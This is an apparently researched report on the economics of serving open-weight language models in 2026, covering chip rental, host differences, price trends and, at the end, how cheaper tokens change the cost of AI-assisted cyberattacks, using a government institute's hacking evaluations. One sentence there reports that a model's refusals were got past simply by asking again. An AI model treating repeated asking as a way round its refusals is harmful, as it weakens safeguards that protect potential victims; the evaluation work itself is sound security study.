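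Customers may have trouble finding the chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reported that on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings and 30% of H100 listings. The shortage then seems to have eased, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

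Customers facing a shortage can buy prepaid blocks of eight H100s from Amazon for $47.76 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026. The eight chips' combined 640 GB of memory is a tight fit for Kimi K2. Customers who can tolerate interruptions can also bid for spare capacity, which Sarı found to be about 46% cheaper than on-demand rental of the same recent chip from the same company. This suits jobs made up of many independent requests, because after an interruption the user only has to repeat the unfinished ones.

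The renter also needs someone who can set up the software. The programs most hosts use, such as vLLM and SGLang, are free and handle batching automatically, so an engineer can get a model they already support running in hours or days. Matching DeepSeek's speeds across hundreds of servers is much harder.

### Smaller models and better chips

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and its active parameter count most affects its speed for a single user. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, so it needs about 160 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Two H200s can hold it, for about $9 an hour in total.

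A machine can also run a model that doesn't fit into its memory, but slowly. *Cacheable by Design?* (2026) tested this with a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that takes up 134 GB. The computer fetched the experts for each token from an ordinary solid-state drive. Each token required about 12 GB of reading, and the drive delivered 2.4 GB a second. Because some of the data was already in memory, the model wrote 0.44 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer took 38 minutes. Batching did not solve the speed problem. The paper's predictions held for up to eight simultaneous streams, but with 32 the computer spent its time swapping data in and out of memory, and total output fell to 0.087 tokens a second.

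Kimi K2 has to read 16 GB of weights for each token, so the same drive would take just under two hours to produce a 1,000-token answer. Keeping the weights in memory is faster. A workstation with more than 500 GB of ordinary memory, read at 200 GB a second, could in theory run K2 at about 12 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for one person. Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would run at fewer than four tokens a second on a similar machine with three times the memory. People can therefore run some very large models without a data centre, but only for one or a few conversations at a time. Running hundreds of agents at once still requires accelerators.

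Better chips cut costs most for hosts with many users. SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 rack served DeepSeek R1 at 54 tokens a second per user for $0.082 per million tokens, compared with $0.59 on H100s. At 100 tokens a second, the cost was $0.11 on the GB200 rack and $2.18 on H100s, a factor of 20. But the rack had 1,554 users in the slower test and 333 in the faster one, and a host with only a handful of requests can't get those savings.

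A newer chip isn't always cheaper. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 with short prompts, the older H200 beat the B200 on cost at every speed, by 18% to 33%. The B200 costs more to rent, and the test used a 4-bit integer format, which probably suits the B200 less well than the 4-bit format Nvidia designed it for.

Software can matter as much as the chip. By November, serving GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 to agents on B200s cost 53% less than in SemiAnalysis' 2 October test on the same hardware, but on AMD's MI355X it cost 7% more than a month earlier. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown only 2.6 times. Its researchers Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that gains in serving can be much larger than gains in raw computing power.

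Developers use part of these savings to release larger models. Generating a token with Kimi K3 takes about 208 billion operations, more than three times as many as with Kimi K2. SemiAnalysis could not get B200 GPUs to serve Kimi K3.1 Pro to agents at 100 tokens a second. Self-hosters may therefore still be unable to run the most capable open models, even as last year's models become easy to run.

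### Why the same weights give different answers

Two hosts with identical copies of Kimi K2 can produce different text from the same prompt. Quantization is the best-known reason. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shifts the model's estimates of which token should come next, usually by very little. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. Hosts can also save memory by compressing the key-value cache, which has similar effects, and they rarely tell customers about it.

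Differences remain even without extra quantization. Chips round the result of every operation, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the sum, and different chips and programs use different orders. The order can also depend on how many other customers' requests are in the batch. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All agreed for the first 102 tokens. When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

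This variation is mostly harmless because no version of the answer is systematically worse. Mistakes in a host's setup are more serious. A host may format conversations differently from how the developer did in training, cut off long prompts, or fail to recognise the model's tool calls. Outsiders struggle to diagnose these problems because they seldom know what a host is running. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found little public information about the chips used for inference, although a model's performance depends closely on them.

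A tester can still compare a host's answers with a reference. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran four of Meta's Llama models from the published weights, collected answers to the same prompts from commercial services, and used a statistical test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. The test found a difference for 11 of 31 services. It may have missed others, because with about ten samples per prompt it typically detected deliberate changes, such as quantization, 77% of the time. It also doesn't measure whether a different model is worse.

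Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier, from 2025, measures tool calling, which matters more to users of agents because an agent that fails to call its tools is nearly useless, however cheap its tokens are. Moonshot sent 2,000 requests to its own service and to other hosts of Kimi K2, then counted how often the model called a tool and how often the call had the right format. On Moonshot's service, the model made 522 calls, all in the right format. Most other hosts came close to that number, but on three the model made only 217, 134 and 94 calls. On another host it made 553 calls, 46 of them malformed.

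Moonshot has a commercial interest in making rivals look worse, but it published the test so that hosts could run it themselves, and its advice was largely about software versions and formatting. Both comparisons are old, and hosts have had time to fix the faults. The comparisons still show that price and quantization, the two things a price tracker lists, don't reveal faults that can ruin an agent's work. A customer can find those faults by sending a sample of real tasks to several hosts before choosing one, and by sending it again whenever the router switches hosts.

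## Are prices falling, and for which models?

Inference became much cheaper in 2026 by some measures and more expensive by others. OpenRouter's customers paid 84% less per token in late November than in early January, but Moonshot's newest model costs more than three times as much as Kimi K2. The measures differ because people use "the price of inference" to mean several things.

### Four measures and an average

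A listed price is what a seller charges for a million tokens of one named model. The price of the best open-weight model is also a listed price, but the model changes whenever a stronger one comes out. The price at constant capability is the lowest price of any model that reaches a chosen score on a test. The cost per task is what a customer pays to finish a piece of work, so it depends on both the number of tokens the model uses and the price per token.

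If *p<sub>m</sub>(t)* is the price of model *m* at time *t*, the price at constant capability for a score *s* is

$$P(s,t) = \min\{\,p_m(t) : \text{score}_m \ge s\,\}$$

A new model can lower this minimum but cannot raise it. The minimum rises only when the cheapest seller charges more or stops selling. The price of the best open-weight model has no similar limit, so its developer can charge whatever customers will pay.

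The price of a given level of performance can fall while the price of a developer's best model rises, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to Willison, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, which had gone on sale on 1 September at $10 and $50. On that index, the price of matching Fable 5.1 therefore fell by 80% in under eight weeks. Over a longer period, the price of Moonshot's best model has risen from the $0.60 and $2.50 charged for Kimi K2.

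News reports often quote a different figure, the average price paid, which is total spending divided by total tokens. It falls when customers move to cheaper models or reuse more cached text, even if no seller changes a price.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token of reaching certain performance levels on six tests had fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, halving about every ten weeks. Across all the performance levels, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year. The fastest falls came near the end of the period studied, April 2023 to March 2025, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

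Prices per token miss part of the cost. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a model with cheap tokens can still produce an expensive answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a whole test by the lowest prices on the market. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

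$$\log(\text{cost}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}_i) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

for each test, where *i* is a model, *t* is time in years, and the logit is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient β<sub>2</sub> is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score, so the cost falls by a factor of *e*<sup>−β<sub>2</sub></sup> each year. The main estimates use only "best-value" models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

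The table shows the factor by which the cost fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals. The science test is GPQA-Diamond, the mathematics test is modelled on an American school competition, and the software test is SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real bugs.

| Models in the estimate | Science | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) |
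| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few |
| All models | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | too few |

The estimated rate of price decline varies almost tenfold depending on the test and models chosen. For a buyer who always switches to the best deal, costs on the science test fall more than fivefold a year. Across all open-weight models, the fall on that test is too small to distinguish from zero. The software estimates are so uncertain that costs could be rising.

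The rate of decline depends even more on the level of ability. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their science score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A newly reached score is expensive because few models can reach it, and the price drops quickly as others catch up. Older abilities have already gone through this drop. Epoch AI's very high rates probably reflect the same effect, along with its earlier period, smaller number of models and use of prices per token.

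*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much slower declines. Du compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three tiers, mainly by input price, and fitted an exponential curve to each tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier (below $0.50 per million tokens) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, equivalent to falling by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. He found no clear trend in the flagship tier (above $5), where the curve accounted for only 3% of the variation.

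Du's result for flagship models follows partly from his method, because a model that sells for less than $5 no longer counts as a flagship, and so that tier's prices can't fall very far. The middle tier has an upper limit of $5, but Du illustrates its price decline with a series that starts with GPT-4 at $30. His tiers also don't measure what a given test score costs, because models improve while staying in the same price range.

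His best-known number is a 600-fold decline, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell by a factor of about 3.9 a year, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is a much better model, so the price of GPT-3's level of ability must have fallen faster.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Their estimate is the best guide for a buyer who is willing to switch models, because it accounts for the number of tokens used and covers many more models than Epoch AI's. However, its data end in November 2025, just before agents began generating most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

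### Why the average fell by 84%

OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.88 per million tokens in early January 2026 and $0.14 in late November. Over the same period, the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold.

Most of this fall came from changes in which models customers used and how they used them, rather than from price cuts. OpenRouter estimated each factor's share with a Shapley decomposition, which changes the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenRouter attributed 33% of the fall to the reuse of cached input, 28% to customers' move to open-weight models, and 16% to the growing share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. The lower launch prices of new models accounted for about 3%.

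爱范儿's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, shows that the share of agents' input that came from a cache rose from 55% at the end of 2025 to 91% by November 2026. Over 2026, agents also went from using 61 input tokens per output token to 94. At Moonshot's launch prices for Kimi K3, with cached input at a tenth of the price of new input, the earlier mix of tokens would cost $1.73 per million and the later one $0.70, a fall of 60% with no change to the price list.

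People who don't use agents have gained less. For API keys that OpenRouter classifies as human, the price per million tokens fell from $0.82 in early January to $0.41 in the week of 9 November. For agents' keys, it fell from $1.00 to $0.12. A company that sends short questions and wants long answers should expect savings closer to those for human keys, or smaller, because it has little repeated text to cache.

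Prices fell on other measures too. On Vercel's competing service, the average price per token fell 23.2% in August, according to Kitson. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price, weighted by tokens, fell 39% from October to November. Both figures are also averages of what customers bought, so they have the same weakness.

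### 732 price changes in 90 days

Listed prices rose nearly as often as they fell. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the listed input and output prices of 421 paid models once a day from 22 August to 19 November. It counted 732 changes, 709 of them on open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones.

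overfeed.news compared prices using a blend of three parts input to one part output. By that measure, 387 changes were cuts and 345 were rises. The median change was large, at 21%, but 41% of the changes returned a model to a price it had already had during the same 90 days. In 89 cases the input and output prices moved in opposite directions, so the same change could lower one customer's bill and raise another's.

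Only 249 models had a price on both the first and the last day. Of these, 188 cost the same, 38 cost more and 23 cost less. Among the 61 that differed, the median change was an 11% increase. This is weak evidence of a general increase because the comparison gives little-used models as much weight as popular ones and leaves out every model launched or withdrawn in between.

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 changed price 49 times, more than any other model. Some of the swings in input prices were enormous:

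| Open-weight model | Input price on 19 November | Range over the 90 days | Highest price as a multiple of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 | $0.90 | $0.21 to $1.60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.05 | $0.003 to $0.30 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.19 | $0.16 to $3.00 | 19 |
| GLM 5.3 | $0.07 | $0.04 to $1.40 | 36 |

OpenRouter lists one price pair for a model that dozens of hosts may sell. The listed price may therefore change when a cheap host joins, leaves or goes offline, even if no host changes what it charges. This would explain why so many prices return to an earlier level.

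Prices remained unstable in November 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 252 price changes, 129 cuts and 123 rises, and half of the changes returned a model to a price it had had in the previous 30 days. GLM 5.3 Flash had fallen from $0.15 to about $0.02 per million input tokens during October and was back at $0.15 by the end of November. A company that had budgeted for input tokens at October's low would then have paid about seven times what it planned.

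### How closed developers cut prices

None of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter changed price in those 90 days. Anthropic's customers still got cheaper tokens, because Anthropic and OpenAI mostly cut prices by releasing new models at lower prices. A tracker that follows each model separately doesn't record these cuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the launches. The table gives the prices of new input, cached input and output per million tokens.

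| Line | Summer 2026 | By the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6: $5 / $0.50 / $30 | GPT-6.1: $2 / $0.10 / $10 |
| OpenAI Luna | GPT-5.6: $1 / $0.10 / $6 | GPT-6: $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5: $5 / $0.50 / $25 | Opus 5.5: $4 / $0.20 / $20 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5: $10 / $1 / $50 | Fable 5.1: $10 / $0.25 / $50 |

The best closed models became slightly cheaper again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both launched at $8 for input and $40 for output.

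Woolf argues that cached input dominates an agent's bill, so the 75% cut in its price for Fable 5.1 lowers the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%. He seems to overestimate the effect. With the average mix for OpenRouter's agents in November, the cut lowers the bill by about 29%, because output at $50 and the 9% of input that isn't cached still cost a lot. Even with 99% of the input cached, the saving is under half.

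### Kimi from K2 to K3.1 Pro

The price of the best open-weight models rose in the summer of 2026. On a three-to-one blend of input and output tokens, Kimi K2 costs $1.08 per million tokens at Novita, the only host still offering it in November. Kimi K3 launched at $6.00, and Kimi K3.1 Pro at $4.00. Moonshot also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast, at twice the price for everything except cached input.

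Size explains part of the increase. Kimi K3 needs a little over three times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2, but its launch price was 5.6 times as high. Moonshot was also short of computing power, and no other company sold the model for the first eleven days. Moonshot could charge more than it had for K2 and still undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, whose comparable models cost $5 for input and $25 to $30 for output in July.

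The price of Kimi K3 fell once other companies had the weights. OpenRouter's listed input price was $0.192 on 19 November, 94% below Moonshot's launch price and less than a third of what Novita charged for the older, weaker Kimi K2. The output price fell less, and the cheapest host still charged $9 in early October.

Moonshot's pricing does not represent all open-weight developers. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 came out a month after Kimi K3 and was listed on 22 August at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, or $2.15 on the same blend. The price increase for the best open-weight model therefore depends on which model is considered best.

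### One request at five hosts

A customer who sorts hosts by input price can choose the wrong one. With *n* input tokens, of which a share *h* comes from the cache, and *m* output tokens, the bill is

$$\text{bill} = n\,[\,h\,p_{\text{cache}} + (1-h)\,p_{\text{in}}\,] + m\,p_{\text{out}}$$

The table applies this to Kimi K3 at five of the hosts listed in *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed*, using their 5 October prices. The agent request is the average size on OpenRouter, about 85,300 input tokens and 900 output tokens. The writing request has 2,000 input tokens, none of them cached, and 10,000 output tokens.

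| Host | Input / cached / output, per million | Agent, nothing cached | Agent, 90% cached | Agent, 99% cached | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.652 / $0.45 / $13.00 | 6.7¢ | 5.2¢ | 5.0¢ | 13.1¢ |
| InferenceNet | $0.67 / $0.22 / $14.00 | 7.0¢ | 3.5¢ | 3.2¢ | 14.1¢ |
| Decart | $1.80 / $0.18 / $9.00 | 16.2¢ | 3.7¢ | 2.5¢ | 9.4¢ |
| DigitalOcean | $2.55 / $0.255 / $12.95 | 22.9¢ | 5.3¢ | 3.5¢ | 13.5¢ |
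| Moonshot | $3.00 / $0.30 / $15.00 | 26.9¢ | 6.2¢ | 4.1¢ | 15.6¢ |

Relace has the lowest input price but gives the lowest bill only when nothing is cached. With 90% cached, InferenceNet is a third cheaper than Relace. With 99% cached, Decart costs half as much as Relace, and even Moonshot is cheaper than Relace, although its input price is more than four times as high. Decart is also the cheapest by far for long answers.

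The bill does not show speed or reliability. InferenceNet took a median of 58 seconds to begin answering and then wrote 7 tokens a second, so a 900-token answer would take about three minutes. A hundred such requests in a row would take an agent more than five hours. Relace would finish each answer in about seven seconds, but its uptime was only 90%.

The share of cached input also depends on the host. Each host keeps its own cache, so when a router moves a conversation, the new host has to process the whole conversation again. Switching from InferenceNet to Decart to save a fraction of a cent would cost 16 cents on the first request.

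These differences help explain why hosts can charge very different prices for the same model and still find customers. 爱范儿 reports that 50 hosts sell one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at prices from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, a 17-fold range. Some buyers are paying for privacy. Accounts that require zero data retention made up 22% of spending on OpenRouter, up from 9% a year earlier.

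### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

A model whose tokens cost a fifth as much still costs more to use if it needs six times as many. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) found an example of this in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*. They gave an agent a small language model's weights and asked it to work out how someone had altered the model, change a particular behaviour, or teach it a skill, without the usual training methods. A score of 0 means no better than the baseline, and 100 means perfect. The costs are based on the developers' list prices.

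| Agent | Weights | Cost per run | Score | Perfect results out of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | $0.61 | 51.0 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4.41 | 37.6 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | closed | $0.12 | 29.0 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with thinking | open | $0.83 | 7.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | $0.06 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without thinking | open | $0.18 | 4.1 | 0 |

With thinking on, Qwen3.8-27B generated 234,000 output tokens per run, about ten times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Qwen's tokens were cheaper, but each run cost 36% more and its results were far worse. Counting the cost of all runs, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $4 per perfect result and Qwen $139, though Qwen's figure is unreliable because it had only one perfect result.

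The cost comparison is less certain than the score comparison. OpenRouter listed Qwen3.8-27B at $2.20 per million output tokens on 19 November, down from $3.20 in August. At that price, 234,000 tokens cost $0.51, so a customer who found a cheap host might pay slightly less than for GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Flash was cheap per run as well as per token. The test is also very different from most people's work, and a model that fails at editing weights may be good at sorting support emails, where it can answer briefly.

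Costs have risen for customers who always want the highest-scoring model. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-setting model on their three tests became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, even as prices per token fell. In their illustration, inference gets ten times cheaper but scoring one percentage point higher takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Only five to seven models set a record on each test, so the range is rough.

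Developers' spending on coding models suggests that many of them care about the cost of finished work. In October and November, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 3.5% of the tokens used for software implementation on OpenRouter and 27% of the spending. Its average price was $0.59 per million tokens, compared with about $0.02 for the most used DeepSeek model. Some of those customers may not have tried the cheaper model, but switching models on OpenRouter takes only a moment.

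### What pushes prices down and up

Better software and model design have probably done the most to lower the price of a given level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues took the price trend for open-weight models, which many hosts sell at thin margins, and divided it by the yearly improvement in hardware, about 1.4 times. That left a gain of about three times a year from things like better training and mixture-of-experts designs. Du attributes almost none of the price drop to hardware, but his method assigns everything it can't otherwise explain to technology, which would include the effect of sellers accepting lower profits.

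Competition also pushes prices down. In Du's data, the price trend breaks in May 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o offered GPT-4's abilities for $5 instead of $30 and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Woolf points out that at the old price, the model would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Serving costs fell as well. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this.

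Rising chip rents put upward pressure on prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that the industry is selling AI at a growing loss. The two trends alone don't establish that, because better software can offset higher rents. If rent rises by 20% while software doubles the tokens a chip produces, the cost per token falls by 40%. Higher rents do hurt a host whose software has stopped improving, and a chip shortage limits price cuts because hosts lack the capacity to serve the customers they would win.

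Some low prices are promotions. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 as a temporary offer and then made the price permanent, while OpenAI announced a three-month price cut of about 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is free to use on OpenRouter, although running it still costs money. A seller may offer free tokens to attract customers, fill idle machines or, in Nvidia's case, encourage demand for its hardware. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero from their data because free offers are a poor guide to cost and can end at any time.

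Hidden subsidies are harder to identify. When OpenRouter lists Kimi K3 input at a twentieth of its launch price, the host may have found a cheaper way to process prompts, be making its money on output, or be losing money to gain traffic. Hosts rarely publish the costs that would show which explanation is right.

Sellers can afford to cut prices as long as customers buy enough extra tokens. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), the price elasticity of demand on OpenRouter fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. An elasticity of 1.2 means that a 1% price cut comes with about 1.2% more tokens, so spending barely grows. If elasticity fell below 1, a price cut would reduce total revenue. In the most recent four weeks of data, token use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed. Hosts that signed expensive chip leases in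 the summer may therefore have to raise prices or close, and when the cheapest host of an older model closes, the price at constant capability goes up.

### The gap between open and closed models

The median list price of closed models is about five or six times that of open ones. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis, compared 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue in November. The median blended price was $1.98 for closed models and $0.35 for open-weight ones, a ratio of 5.6. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, an undated forum post by the makers of a price index, covers 1,752 offers from 44 sellers and puts open models 81% below closed ones, a ratio of 5.3.

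Both sources describe the gap between closed and open prices as stable, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap's size. The Stochastic Parrot compared the November 2026 prices of models that joined OpenRouter in different years. It found that the gap is about as wide among old models as among new ones, but it has no record of what anyone paid in 2023. Its confidence interval for the yearly change in the ratio of closed to open prices is also wide, running from a 46% fall to a 29% rise. The forum post follows prices over time, but only for about a year.

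Neither comparison adjusts for ability, and the price gap between the strongest open and closed models has narrowed. When Kimi K3 launched in July at $3 for input and $15 for output, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. By late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list price, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. The cheapest closed models are now also close in price to cheap open ones. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, while DeepSeek V4 Flash launched in April at $0.14 and $0.28. For an agent with November's average mix of tokens, Luna costs about 2.3 cents per million tokens and DeepSeek about 1.8 cents.

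The main price advantage of an open-weight model may therefore come some months after its release, when many hosts sell it. Only OpenAI sets the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, but any qualifying host has been able to undercut Moonshot on Kimi K3.1 Pro since the weights were released on 4 November. If the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro follows the same path as that of Kimi K3, input will cost a small fraction of $2 by the spring.

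## How much a lower price helps an attacker

If Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes much cheaper by the spring, criminals will pay the lower price too. How much that helps them depends on how much of their budget they spend on tokens and how often their attempts succeed.

### The cost of one success

Suppose an attacker pays *c* for the tokens in one attempt and *v* for everything else the attempt needs, such as a person's time to check the result. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Before starting, the attacker spends *S* on tools and preparation, which last for *n* successes. The expected cost of one success is then

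$$E = \frac{c+v}{q} + \frac{S}{n}$$

A price cut lowers *c* and any part of *S* spent on tokens. The table uses invented numbers for four kinds of attempt and leaves out set-up costs.

| Kind of attempt | Tokens | Other costs | Chance of success | Cost per success | After a 90% cut in token prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attack that a program checks | $1 | $0.01 | 1% | $101 | $11 |
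| Attempt that a person has to check | $1 | $20 | 1% | $2,100 | $2,010 |
| Laboratory experiment | $50 | $10,000 | 5% | $201,000 | $200,100 |
| Task the model cannot do | $1 | $0.01 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |

Only the first attacker gains much from a lower price. Hacking is often like the first attacker's case, because an exploit either works or fails and a program can usually check which. The attacker can then discard 99 failures without looking at them.

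The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But a model that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail the same way all 300 times, however little the attempts cost.

The number of targets also matters, because an attacker can often reuse an exploit. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that attackers using a cheap open-weight model broke into 395 organisations in one campaign. A $1,000 exploit that worked on that many organisations would cost about $2.50 per victim.

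### What the AI Security Institute measured

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the success rates and costs of two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared them with earlier closed models.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

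The second part tested whole attacks on simulated networks. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

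Together, the two parts put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models AISI tested through most of 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The difference in price was much larger for DeepSeek than for Z.ai:

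| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| Network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

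The last two rows give the cost of a success only for tasks where neither model ever failed, so *q* is 1 and a success costs the same as an attempt. On harder tasks, a cheap model's failures offset some of its price advantage. A DeepSeek run costs about a thirty-ninth as much as a GLM-5.2 run, so DeepSeek costs less per success on any attack where it succeeds more than about a thirty-ninth as often. A lower price doesn't help if the model can't finish the attack. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from too little hacking skill or trouble following a long plan.

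The prices are also less certain than they appear. AISI used the developers' list prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its actual bills may have differed. DeepSeek's $1.19 is about 1.2 cents per million tokens, which is only possible if nearly all the input comes from a cache. In November, OpenRouter listed input for one version of V4 Pro at $0.90 per million tokens. At that price, 100 million tokens with nothing cached would cost $90, slightly more than the run on Opus.

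The networks were easier to attack than many real ones. They had no staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a defended network, an attacker might be locked out after one conspicuous mistake, so cheap repeat attempts would be worth much less. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the narrow tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

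### Large victims and small ones

Whether $85 is a lot depends on what a successful attack earns. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a worked example for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In the example, ten groups each make 200 attempts a year. Of those attempts, 6.4% succeed, and each success does $800,000 of damage, for total damage of about $102 million a year.

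A successful attack earns the group $165,000 on average, which comes to about $2.1 million a year split among ten people. As a check, the paper scales these earnings up to 3,000 criminals and gets about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

Suppose one of these groups used an AI agent for every attempt and paid the prices AISI found for a network run. The table applies an assumed success rate of 6.4% to every model, which overstates how often the weaker ones would succeed. It includes only the cost of tokens.

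| Tokens per attempt | Tokens per success | Left over from a $165,000 victim | Left over from a $1,000 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 (Claude Opus) | $1,328 | $163,672 | a loss of $328 |
| $46 (GLM-5.2) | $719 | $164,281 | $281 |
| $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | $19 | $164,981 | $981 |

A group that attacks large companies raises its income by less than 1% when it switches from the most expensive model to the cheapest, so it would pay the higher price for a model that succeeded slightly more often. The same switch turns a loss into a profit for someone who attacks dentists and village schools.

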